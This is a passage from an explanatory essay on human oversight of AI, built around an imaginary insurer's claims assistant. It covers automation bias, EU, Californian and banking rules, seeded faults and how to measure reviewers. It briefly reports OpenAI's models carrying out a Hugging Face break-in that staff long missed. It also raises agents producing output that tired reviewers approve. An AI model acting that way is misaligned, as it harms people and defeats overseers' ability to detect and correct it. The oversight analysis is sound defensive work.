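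She rarely has to. If the company keeps both, and people go on catching the same 2 novel faults, it prevents at least 89 + 2*k* units of harm:

| Harm of a novel fault | Gate alone | People alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 16 | 91 |
| 37.5 | 89 | 89 | 164 |
| 100 | 89 | 214 | 289 |

Using both always beats the gate alone by 2*k* units. It beats people alone by at least 75 units, because the gate catches 75 more familiar faults than people do. Using both is better even though the table assumes that people catch no familiar fault that the gate misses. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught a few such faults.

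This result assumes that the gate does not make people less vigilant. If people relax and catch only one novel fault instead of two, the company prevents 89 + *k* units with both, and would do better with people alone if *k* were above 75. If people stop catching novel faults altogether, the threshold falls back to 37.5. In general, people alone do better only if the novel faults they miss when the gate is in place would do more harm than the 75 extra familiar faults that the gate stops.

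A gate could also make people more vigilant. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited budget and compares a system that requests approval hundreds of times with one that requests it five times. After three hundred harmless requests, a reviewer is likely to approve a malicious one without reading it, so the system that requests approval more often can protect less. If a gate handled the routine cases and the insurer's staff then caught three novel faults instead of two, using both the gate and the staff would be better still.

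Yan's experiment offers some discouraging evidence on whether people decide more carefully when they have fewer requests to review. A second group of 44 participants had an AI model that allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to them, including all seven unrequested ones. They blocked 53.9 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6 per cent among people who decided on all 18 actions. The difference is too small to mean much with so few participants, but sparing people eight requests did not make them much more careful. Eight may be too few to matter, since people are unlikely to tire in two minutes.

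Laboratory studies of complacency suggest that people with other work to do pay less attention to a system that usually performs well, so a gate would probably make them somewhat less vigilant. But people can also miss problems without a gate. OpenAI's staff did not notice the worst of the Hugging Face break-in, although no automated monitor was covering those tests. Someone who catches only 14 of 100 obviously dangerous commands while clicking through requests is also unlikely to catch two in five subtle ones the same way. People are more likely to find novel faults by reading logs, talking to customers or trying out the model, and a gate for single actions does not prevent them from doing any of this.

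The fifth premise is therefore false of gates in general, though it can be true of a company that installs a gate, lets its people stop investigating and runs a system whose unforeseen faults could do serious harm.

Using both also works less well if people can overrule the gate. In Yan's second group, the model referred every unrequested action to a person, and people approved 46 per cent of them. If the insurer's staff could release what its gate stopped, and did so at the same rate, only 48 of the 89 familiar faults that the gate catches would stay blocked.

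## What laws and commitments require of human overseers

A company might keep its overseers investigating because it values their work, or because a law or a promise obliges it to. The European Union and California have passed relevant laws, six AI companies have made promises to the White House, and American bank regulators have published guidance on older kinds of model. For each of these, could a company comply using only automated evidence, such as logs, test scores and training records, while nobody there understood the risk?

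### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These are either safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices, or systems used for sensitive purposes listed in an annex, such as hiring, education and asylum. For insurance, the annex covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so the imaginary insurer's claims assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but it can still illustrate what Article 14 requires.

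The European Commission's *Article 14* is the current official text and includes amendments up to 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires providers, the companies that develop a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Under paragraph 3, the amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the company that uses it.

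Paragraph 4 describes what overseers must be in a position to do:

| Overseers must be able to | What this could mean at the insurer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it well enough to detect and address anomalies | Discovering that the model wrongly refuses most flood claims |
| Remain aware that they may rely on its output too much | Remembering that a "pass" does not settle whether to approve an update |
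| Interpret its output correctly | Recognising that "water damage, exclusion 4b" is the wrong reason to refuse a flood claim |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Paying a claim that the assistant recommended refusing |
| Intervene, or bring it safely to a halt | Switching off the assistant during a flood and sending claims to adjusters |

Paragraph 5 covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, and requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. The law can waive this for police, migration and border authorities. In Skitka's experiment, a second person made no reliable difference to errors, but those pairs worked side by side, and two people who check separately may do better.

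The second row of the table is unusual because the Act names automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that this is the first EU law to refer explicitly to a cognitive bias, and note that the Act names no other. During drafting, the European Parliament also warned that people who supervise machines miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills. The final text omits that warning, so Article 14 addresses excessive trust in a machine but not the loss of skill that may follow.

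Paragraph 4 requires the provider to supply the system in a way that lets overseers understand it, but does not directly require overseers to understand it.

### Providers, deployers and AI literacy

The European Commission's *Article 26* comes closer to requiring actual understanding. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that EU financial law already imposes, so an insurer that deploys a high-risk system might have to do little new monitoring.

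Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act requires the provider to make overseers aware of automation bias, although many of the causes lie with the deployer. A software company can show the head of claims a warning, but it cannot reduce her workload or give her time to read the log. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat displaying a notice as enough to meet the duty.

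Skitka's results suggest that a notice would achieve little, although explaining the typical errors might help somewhat. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a notice should not be enough legally either, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also think deployers share the duty, because the competence Article 26 requires should include knowing about automation bias. Both readings are plausible, but no court has had the chance to confirm them.

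Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to all AI systems, including the insurer's assistant. It originally required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, taking account of what staff know and how they will use the system, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers justified the change by saying that the stricter duty did not suit every company and burdened small ones. A company could probably comply by offering a suitable course and recording who attended, even if staff learned little.

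### When the European rules apply

The same regulation postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording, so as of December 2026 neither article binds any company. They will apply to the high-risk purposes listed in the annex from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, and to high-risk systems in products from 2 August 2028. The technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, as were the national authorities that will enforce the rules.

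Some systems will be exempt for longer. If a company puts a high-risk system into service before the relevant date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that replaces the language model inside an older system will have to decide whether this counts as a significant change. The Commission can also limit Article 14 for some products where other EU safety law offers equivalent protection, and has until 2 August 2027 to specify which. Under the 2026 amendments, Article 14 no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

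### Noticing when to intervene

The insurer's head of claims always had a button to reject the update, but she did not know there was a reason to press it. As the World Economic Forum essay argues, a law can ensure that someone is able to intervene, but not that they will know when to.

Article 14 is meant to address this by requiring that overseers be able to detect anomalies, but it is hard to prove that a company has failed to comply. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that awareness is a state of mind, and that one bad decision is rarely enough to prove automation bias. An authority could recreate the working conditions and test people in them, but this would be slow and expensive. They expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the records, including how long each decision took.

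Suppose the insurer's records show that the head of claims approved each of the last 20 updates within a minute of opening the summary. An expert could reasonably conclude that she had not examined the updates. Half an hour on each would look much better in the records, but she might have spent that time on the wrong file. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most programmers who missed a silent defect had made extra checks.

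It can also be unclear what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider considers it unfair if any group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. The tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, a ratio of 75 per cent. An overseer who accepts this result may be deferring to the machine, or may have good grounds for thinking the selection fair, and European courts judge discrimination more by context than by a fixed ratio. The flood claims would be an easier case because the policies state what they cover.

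Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to the latest research on how people work with AI. They suggest that the best safeguard might be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but doubt that lawmakers would demand this for every high-risk system.

European privacy law is stricter about reviewers who merely approve what a machine recommends. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice found that a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily, even if someone at the lender formally decides. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under privacy law. But the restriction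 has exceptions, such as when the customer consents, and it protects people from particular decisions without requiring anyone to understand the system's wider risks.

On a fair reading, the AI Act does not allow a company to rely on automated evidence that nobody understands, because Article 26 requires competent overseers. But an inspector would probably see training certificates, job descriptions, logs and a working stop button. An insurer could produce all of these without anyone knowing about the flood problem, so the inspector would have to question the overseers to find out whether they knew.

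### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The policies still reassure the public, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm. If the algorithm then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who should have caught the mistake.

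Green would instead place the burden on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it.

An exemption in the AI Act illustrates his concern. A provider can decide that a system for one of the listed purposes is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. One permitted ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias may make such a review largely ineffective, and that no authority checks the provider's decision beforehand. The promise of a human reviewer can therefore exempt a system from the rules that would make the review effective.

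There is still a good case for keeping oversight rules, because without them a company could leave nobody with the authority to stop a system. People also miss fewer problems in some conditions than in others. Participants in Yan's experiment blocked about 60 per cent of an assistant's unrequested actions when they decided on all of them. A safeguard that catches 60 per cent of problems is worth having, provided nobody treats it as a reason to accept a worse system. The AI Act partly guards against worse systems by also setting requirements for data, accuracy and risk management.

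The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, takes a middle position in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It warns that adding a person does not by itself improve outcomes and should not be a way to deflect accountability. But it thinks oversight can work if organisations structure it carefully and give overseers enough time, training and authority. This is compatible with Green's demand for evidence, since lawmakers could keep the duty to have overseers and also require companies to show that their overseers catch errors.

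### California's frontier AI law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets disclosure rules for developers of the most powerful AI models. As signed in September 2025, it places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to the death of more than 50 people in a single incident. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model.

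When such a company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played in them. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, assesses how California should put the law into practice. It describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they have most of the expertise, while public bodies check their claims. Disclosure should also give lawmakers evidence for later rules, so they don't have to choose between acting too early and acting too late.

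The report calls SB 53 a critical first step. It also finds that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluating models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Important details remain open, including how specific the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome, including one now at the Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic, and an adviser now at OpenAI.

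A company could automate much of the work of complying with SB 53. Software could run the tests, and a language model could draft the framework and the summaries. The law forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a statement can be true even if nobody at the company understands it. Publishing the documents at least lets outsiders read them and ask questions.

Incident reporting depends more on someone noticing a problem, because the 15 days begin only when the company discovers the incident. OpenAI took a week after the worst of the Hugging Face break-in to find evidence that its own models were responsible. Even if a break-in like that counts as a critical safety incident, a company would not have to report one it never noticed. This is one reason to take Carnegie's concern about incident information seriously.

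### The White House commitments

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In *AISN #83*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write that "super intelligence" here means AI. They list the signatory as xAI, SpaceX's AI business, rather than SpaceX. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

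The accord initially had no deadlines. The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first ones on 3 December. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that by 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. There is no penalty for missing the date. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

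A company can meet the December deadline with an organisation chart and a signed contract, before the new team or the auditor has examined any models. It will also hire its auditor before the control standards are due, so the company and the auditor may not know exactly what the auditor should check. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor's independence is also a problem.

The internal team may matter more for understanding, because its members will work with the models every day and can gain knowledge that a visiting auditor lacks. However, the deadlines do not ensure that team members will investigate anything themselves rather than just watch a dashboard, or that the board will hear what they find.

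### Effective challenge in banking

American bank regulators better describe the person all these rules need. Banks have long used statistical models for decisions such as who gets a loan, and a faulty model can cost them a lot of money. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on managing this risk with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

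The guidance recommends "effective challenge", in which experts critically analyse a model throughout its life, not just before its first use. The experts need enough knowledge to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough influence in the organisation to get the model changed.

At the insurer, no one person has all these qualities. The data scientists understand the model, but they built the update and want it to go ahead. The adjuster who found three wrongly refused flood claims is independent and knows insurance, but he can only send an email. The head of claims can reject the update but has not read the log. The insurer would have effective challenge if it gave the adjuster time to test the model properly and the power to delay its release.

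Some of the guidance would also suit companies that buy their AI from a developer. A bank may not receive the code or data behind a vendor's model, but sound practice still includes learning how the model works and comparing its results with actual outcomes. The regulators also say that material risk can remain even after rigorous testing, so the people who use a model's output should know its limitations.

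A bank that had only automated test results would not have effective challenge, because nobody would be questioning the tests. But it would not be breaking a rule, because the guidance sets no enforceable standards. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, and can act only if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or a violation of the law.

The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. If a bank replaced a traditional loan model with a language model, the guidance would not cover the new model, and the bank would have to rely on its general risk management to decide what controls to apply. KPMG (2026) reported in April that the regulators planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including these newer kinds.

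## Designing gates that keep people informed

A company can keep its automated gates and still have people who understand the risks, but it has to give those people work that builds understanding. Mitchell and colleagues listed ways to do this for AI agents, from enforced breaks to planted errors. Most of these methods come from research on automation, medicine and interface design, so they may not work for people who oversee AI. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that controlled studies of AI oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI at work.

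Planted errors may make a reviewer who rarely sees a real one more attentive, but they add to the workload of an adjuster who already gets too many alerts. The insurer therefore has to work out which problem it has before choosing a remedy.

### Predictions and prompts against complacency

An overseer who has already seen a "pass" has little reason to keep thinking. One remedy is software that hides the result until she has recorded her own view. Mitchell and colleagues call this a pre-commitment mechanism.

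Predicting the score for each type of claim can expose failures that predicting only the overall score would miss. If the insurer's head of claims predicted an overall score of 95 per cent, the actual score of 96.2 per cent would only reassure her. If she also had to predict the score for each type of claim, she might write 95 per cent for floods and then find that the model got at most 10 of 40 right, a gap of at least 70 points that she could hardly overlook. This requires the software to report results by type of claim, which the insurer's test did not do.

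A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person reason. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several on 199 people, who had to choose which ingredient in a meal to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested an ingredient and was right three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion with an explanation. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait for it or ask for it.

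| Share of answers with the right ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers, and it did no measurable harm over the whole task. People who never saw the wrong suggestion still did much better, so forcing reduces the influence of a bad recommendation but does not eliminate it.

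Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a company that asks its staff which version they prefer may choose the one that reduces overreliance the least. The designs also gave more help to people who enjoy hard thinking than to people who don't.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to work out what would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth got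 no prompt.

People who examined assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people who answered the what-if question, but neither group differed reliably from people with no prompt. Users nevertheless found the what-if question more helpful.

The paper also reports an analysis that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, in which people given the assumptions prompt did significantly worse than those given no prompt. That result is hard to interpret because the analysis ranks the four groups in exactly the opposite order to the raw figures. It also shows people doing better on the faulty tasks, while the raw figures show them doing worse. A coding error could explain both reversals, in which case the prompt helped. The insurer should not rely on such prompts until somebody repeats the experiment.

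In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants checked an agent's work in a new interface that spelled out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. They found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. For a refused claim, a link to the exact clause in the customer's policy would therefore probably help more than a paragraph of reasons.

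Predictions and prompts take time, and people soon learn to complete them with little thought. The head of claims could type 95 in every box, or paste in last month's reasons. The insurer can make this less likely by using predictions and prompts only for a few large decisions and by asking for statements that the results can contradict. A box labelled "I have considered the risks" is no better than the word "Verify", which Skitka's students ignored on their screens.

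### Seeded faults

A seeded fault is an error that someone plants in the work to see whether reviewers catch it. Airports have used this method for many years. Their X-ray systems occasionally insert a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the screen immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag.

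Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw over four years at a European airport. To check whether the scores reflected how well screeners detect real threats, they compared them with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79 per cent of these items. Those who scored higher on planted images also did better in the covert tests, but scores on planted images were higher overall. Similarly, a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of planted faults will probably catch a smaller share of real ones.

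Planting may also make people better at the job, because they look harder for things they expect to find. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search screens full of letters for a rare T among many Ls. When 50 extra screens, each containing a T, were mixed in, students found more of the rare Ts and raised no more false alarms. In a later experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and planting only Ts made them no better at finding Os.

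In a version where one letter made up 80 per cent of the planted targets, detection rose from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent. Eye tracking showed that students inspected no more of the screen than before but looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had met most often, which may explain the improvement.

This is a serious limit for AI oversight, because silent defects are usually faults that nobody thought to plant. Adjusters who see planted promises of money may get better at spotting such promises but no better at spotting wrongly refused flood claims. Claims differ from letters, and people who understand the work may generalise more. Becker and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which planted guns and knives improved detection of other guns and knives. The insurer should still have someone outside the team keep inventing new kinds of fault, using complaints and other companies'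 incidents.

Expectation seems to matter more than feedback. In an experiment described in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Schwark and colleagues falsely told people they had missed targets, which made them more willing to report a target and better at finding the ones that were there. An employer could copy this only by lying to its staff, but it can raise their expectations honestly by planting faults and telling them that it does so.

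Reviewers can also learn to recognise the fakes. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed 600 images to 83 screeners. About one planted image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything around it. The researchers estimate that without such images the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent. Planted images looked artificial much less often inside full bags than among loose items in a tray. By analogy, the insurer should alter real claims with a long history instead of inventing customers who have none.

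Familiarity may be harder to prevent. At Buser and colleagues' airport, catch rates rose over the four years until the scores no longer separated good screeners from very good ones. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognize the images. The researchers recommend replacing the easiest images when the average catch rate approaches 90 per cent. They also want covert tests to continue, because a screener may wrongly relax about a bag once the system has told her it contains no planted threat.

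The insurer would have to pay someone to write the faults and make certain that no planted reply ever reaches a customer.

### Fewer and better alerts

More planted faults would not help an adjuster who is tired of warnings. She needs fewer of them, and a larger share of them must be real. Mitchell and colleagues recommend specifying in advance what an agent may do without approval, so that people's attention goes to decisions that need it. The insurer could sort the assistant's actions into tiers:

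- A rude reply goes into a log, from which somebody reads a sample.
- A promise of money waits for an adjuster.
- A refusal of more than $10,000 waits for an adjuster, who also reads the customer's policy.

The timing of a gate matters as much as the severity of the action it covers. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that if an opaque agent does something irreversible before it asks, the person is notified but has no control. A refusal letter is only partly reversible, because the insurer can still pay but some customers will never appeal.

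People also reject plans more often than permission requests, which suggests that they engage more with a whole piece of work than with its fragments. Mitchell and colleagues therefore propose batch review, in which an agent finishes a logical unit of work and then presents all its changes together. This suits work that the insurer can still undo.

The case for tiers and batches is based mostly on research about fatigue, not on trials with AI overseers. Huegli (2021) writes in *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance* that how often operators act on alarms depends on the alarms' precision. If so, reducing the number of alerts may achieve little unless the remaining ones are more often right. Having fewer decisions to make did not make Yan's participants much more careful.

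Buyers can reduce the review load by choosing a different model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. Reaching 76 per cent reliability required people to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. On 5,000 replies a week, a similar difference would mean 480 extra reviews, and the insurer would not see this in an accuracy score.

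Limiting how many replies people review protects them directly. Suppose the insurer decides that its adjusters can properly read 150 held replies a week. It then needs a rule for any extra replies, which could wait until Monday or go to a colleague from another team. Without such a rule, the operations team will be tempted to raise the monitor's threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 whenever the queue is long, which would shorten the queue but increase the misses. The insurer can prevent this by refusing to change the threshold without a new estimate of the misses.

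To estimate misses, somebody has to read replies that the monitor passed. In the insurer's typical week there are 4,860 of these, 10 of which break a rule. A weekly random sample of 100 would include a violation about once every five weeks. But suppose 400 of the passed replies scored between 0.6 and 0.8, and six of the ten violations are among them. Reading 80 from that band would find 1.2 violations a week on average. The insurer should still read another 20 drawn at random from everything below 0.6, because the monitor's scores were most wrong for the violations in that range.

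Even so, most of the replies will be harmless, and after a few months the reader may sign off the sample unread. Seeding two or three faults among the 100 replies would keep her expecting to find some and show whether she is still reading.

### Testing controls instead of records

Checkbox auditing needs a different remedy, because an attentive reviewer may still be checking the wrong thing. To test the controls themselves, an auditor could feed the monitor a reply that promises money the policy does not cover, and see whether the monitor stops it, whether an adjuster rewrites it, and how long both take. She can learn from records only that the insurer has a procedure for switching the assistant off, so she could also have the operations team switch it off on a quiet Sunday and time how long claims take to reach human adjusters.

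Summaries need a similar test. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking an agent's account of its actions against the raw log. At the insurer, an auditor could pick two of last year's one-page update summaries and compare each with the wrong answers in the test log. If the summaries regularly left out the worst problem, the head of claims has been making decisions without knowing about it, even if she read them carefully.

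The reviewer should also gain nothing from a favourable answer. Mitchell and colleagues call this role separation and add that companies should drop targets that penalise people for scrutiny, such as volume of output. The best evidence for role separation comes from the Gujarat pollution audits. The head of claims has a mild conflict of interest because a faster assistant cuts her department's costs, and her data scientists have a stronger one because they built the update.

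Independent reviewers may understand the work poorly if they are too far removed from it. The insurer could borrow an adjuster from another region who knows what a flood policy covers and whose bonus does not depend on the release. The adjuster would also need the power to delay the release.

Tests of controls can become a formality too. If the auditor sends the same forbidden reply every January, the operations team will make sure the monitor catches that reply. If she finds no failures for three years, either the company's controls are excellent or her tests are too easy. She should change the test each time, give no warning, and publish the failures inside the company.

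### Keeping overseers in practice

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. At the insurer, each adjuster might decide ten claims a month before seeing the assistant's recommendation. At 20 minutes a claim, this would take her about three and a half hours.

Nobody has shown that such practice preserves the skill of people who oversee AI. On the evidence so far, newcomers have more to gain from it than veterans, so the insurer could start with them. The practice would also give the insurer ten fresh human answers per adjuster each month, which it could compare with the assistant's and add to its tests. The head of claims would then know whether her staff could still do the work, which the insurer's dashboard cannot show.

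Rotating people between tasks can reduce fatigue or loss of skill, depending on how long each turn lasts. The airport screeners in Buser and colleagues' study changed position about every 20 minutes, which rests their eyes. To maintain skills, a data scientist might spend two weeks a year at the claims desk, and an adjuster might spend two weeks writing tests. People who change jobs too often leave just as they have learned a system's quirks, and the Financial Conduct Authority found fewer incidents at firms whose governance had been stable for more than a year, so a short placement every year is probably better than a new job every six months.

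Reading raw outputs is the easiest exercise, but the overseer should choose which outputs to read based on what she wants to learn. If the head of claims read 30 of the 2,000 test claims at random, she would have only a 36 per cent chance of seeing even one wrongly refused flood claim. If she read 30 of the 76 wrong answers, she would see about 12 and would almost certainly notice the pattern. She still needs the random sample, which shows her what the assistant normally does and can include errors that the test did not recognise.

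All of these exercises are easy to fake. An adjuster can choose ten simple claims or consult a chatbot on his phone, and a manager can tick "30 outputs read" without reading them. It helps to ask the manager for something she could supply only if she had read the outputs, such as the reply that surprised her most. It also helps to have a colleague respond to what she finds, because if nobody ever does, she will reasonably conclude that nobody needs it.

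### Measuring oversight

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74 per cent of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the work. Yet companies that test their models thoroughly seldom test their reviewers, and having an approval button doesn't show how well the review works. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring what reviewers detect, how well they intervene, how long they take, how much strain they are under and whether the system recovers afterwards.

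Catching seeded faults is the most direct measure, but small numbers say very little. Suppose that reviewers catch a share *r* of *n* planted faults. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true catch rates that are compatible with this result at 95 per cent confidence:

[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

| Faults caught | Share caught | 95% interval |
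|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 40% | 22% to 61% |
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 40 of 100 | 40% | 31% to 50% |

A team that catches 8 of 20 planted faults might be catching anywhere from a fifth to three-fifths of all such faults. If it catches 12 of 20 after a training course, the course may have helped, but chance could explain the difference. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement in the catch rate from 40 to 60 per cent, the insurer would need about 100 planted faults before the course and 100 after it.

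If the insurer planted four faults a week, it would need 25 weeks to reach 100. With five adjusters, each would have reviewed only about 20, so the result would describe the team and not any one person. At the airport, Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 planted images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression, as long as the images were hard enough. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score affects someone's job, and this took an average of 214 images in half a year. The insurer will never have enough data to rank its adjusters fairly this way.

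Other measures cost less because the insurer already has the data or can get it in an hour. Each of them can go wrong:

| Measure | Warning sign | How staff can game it | How it becomes surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded faults | The team catches fewer than last year | Warn each other about the plants | Managers discipline individuals on the basis of a few misses |
| Review time against complexity | A new model takes no longer to review than a reworded greeting | Leave the file open over lunch | Software logs every pause |
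| Override rate | Reviewers disagree with the AI less and less | Reject a few harmless items each week | Managers question everyone who is above or below average |
| Awareness questions | The overseer cannot name the system's worst weakness | Share the answers | The quiz turns into an exam that decides promotions |

Mitchell and colleagues warn that records of how people oversee AI are a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer can later use to judge performance. They also warn that these records are subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop working once people have a reason to aim for it. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores on planted images, and the European Union requires extra training for those who score below a threshold. An insurer with far less data would do better to report results by team, keep them out of appraisals and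 delete individual records after a few months.

The measures are more informative together. A falling override rate can mean that the model has improved or that reviewers have given up. If reviewers still catch as many seeded faults as before, the model has probably improved. If they catch fewer and also spend less time on complex updates, the insurer should worry. The awareness questions are the hardest to game if they change each time, because the easiest way to prepare for them is then to read the log. Self-rated confidence is not worth collecting, because it tracked success poorly in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

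Two measures in the inventory are new proposals by Mitchell and colleagues, who present no test of either. One tracks whether a reviewer requests more information when the stakes rise. The other tracks whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires. Such a change might mean that training has favoured output that tired people approve. Both measures are plausible, but a reviewer who knows the system well may have good reason to ask fewer questions, and an agent may write more confidently because the task has become easier.

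These figures all describe the reviewers, but oversight is meant to protect other people. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as effective when it makes harm less likely and less severe. The insurer's closest measure of harm is the number of refusals it reverses on appeal, together with a review of refusals that customers did not appeal. This works for frequent harms, but for a disaster that has never happened, the company has only the indirect measures.

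### The insurer's pipeline, redesigned

The insurer can keep all five of its steps and most of its software while changing where in the process people have to think and what they put in writing.

| Step | What stays automated | What a person decides | What the person writes down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Checking that records exist and that the test report matches the stored answers | Whether to waive a missing record | The reason, and the date on which the waiver ends |
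| Accuracy test | Running 2,000 old claims; blocking the update below 95 per cent overall or 90 per cent for any type of claim | Whether the wrong answers share a cause | A prediction for each type of claim before the scores appear; afterwards, what the errors have in common |
| Bias test | Comparing payment rates; blocking a gap of more than three points | What to do about groups that are too small to compare | Which groups remain untested, and until when |
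| Approval | Releasing small changes, such as a reworded greeting | Whether to release a new model | The most likely serious failure, and what evidence would make her withdraw the model |
| Monitoring | Holding replies that score above 0.8; drawing the weekly sample | Whether to release or rewrite each held reply; whether a sampled reply was a miss | The cause of each miss |

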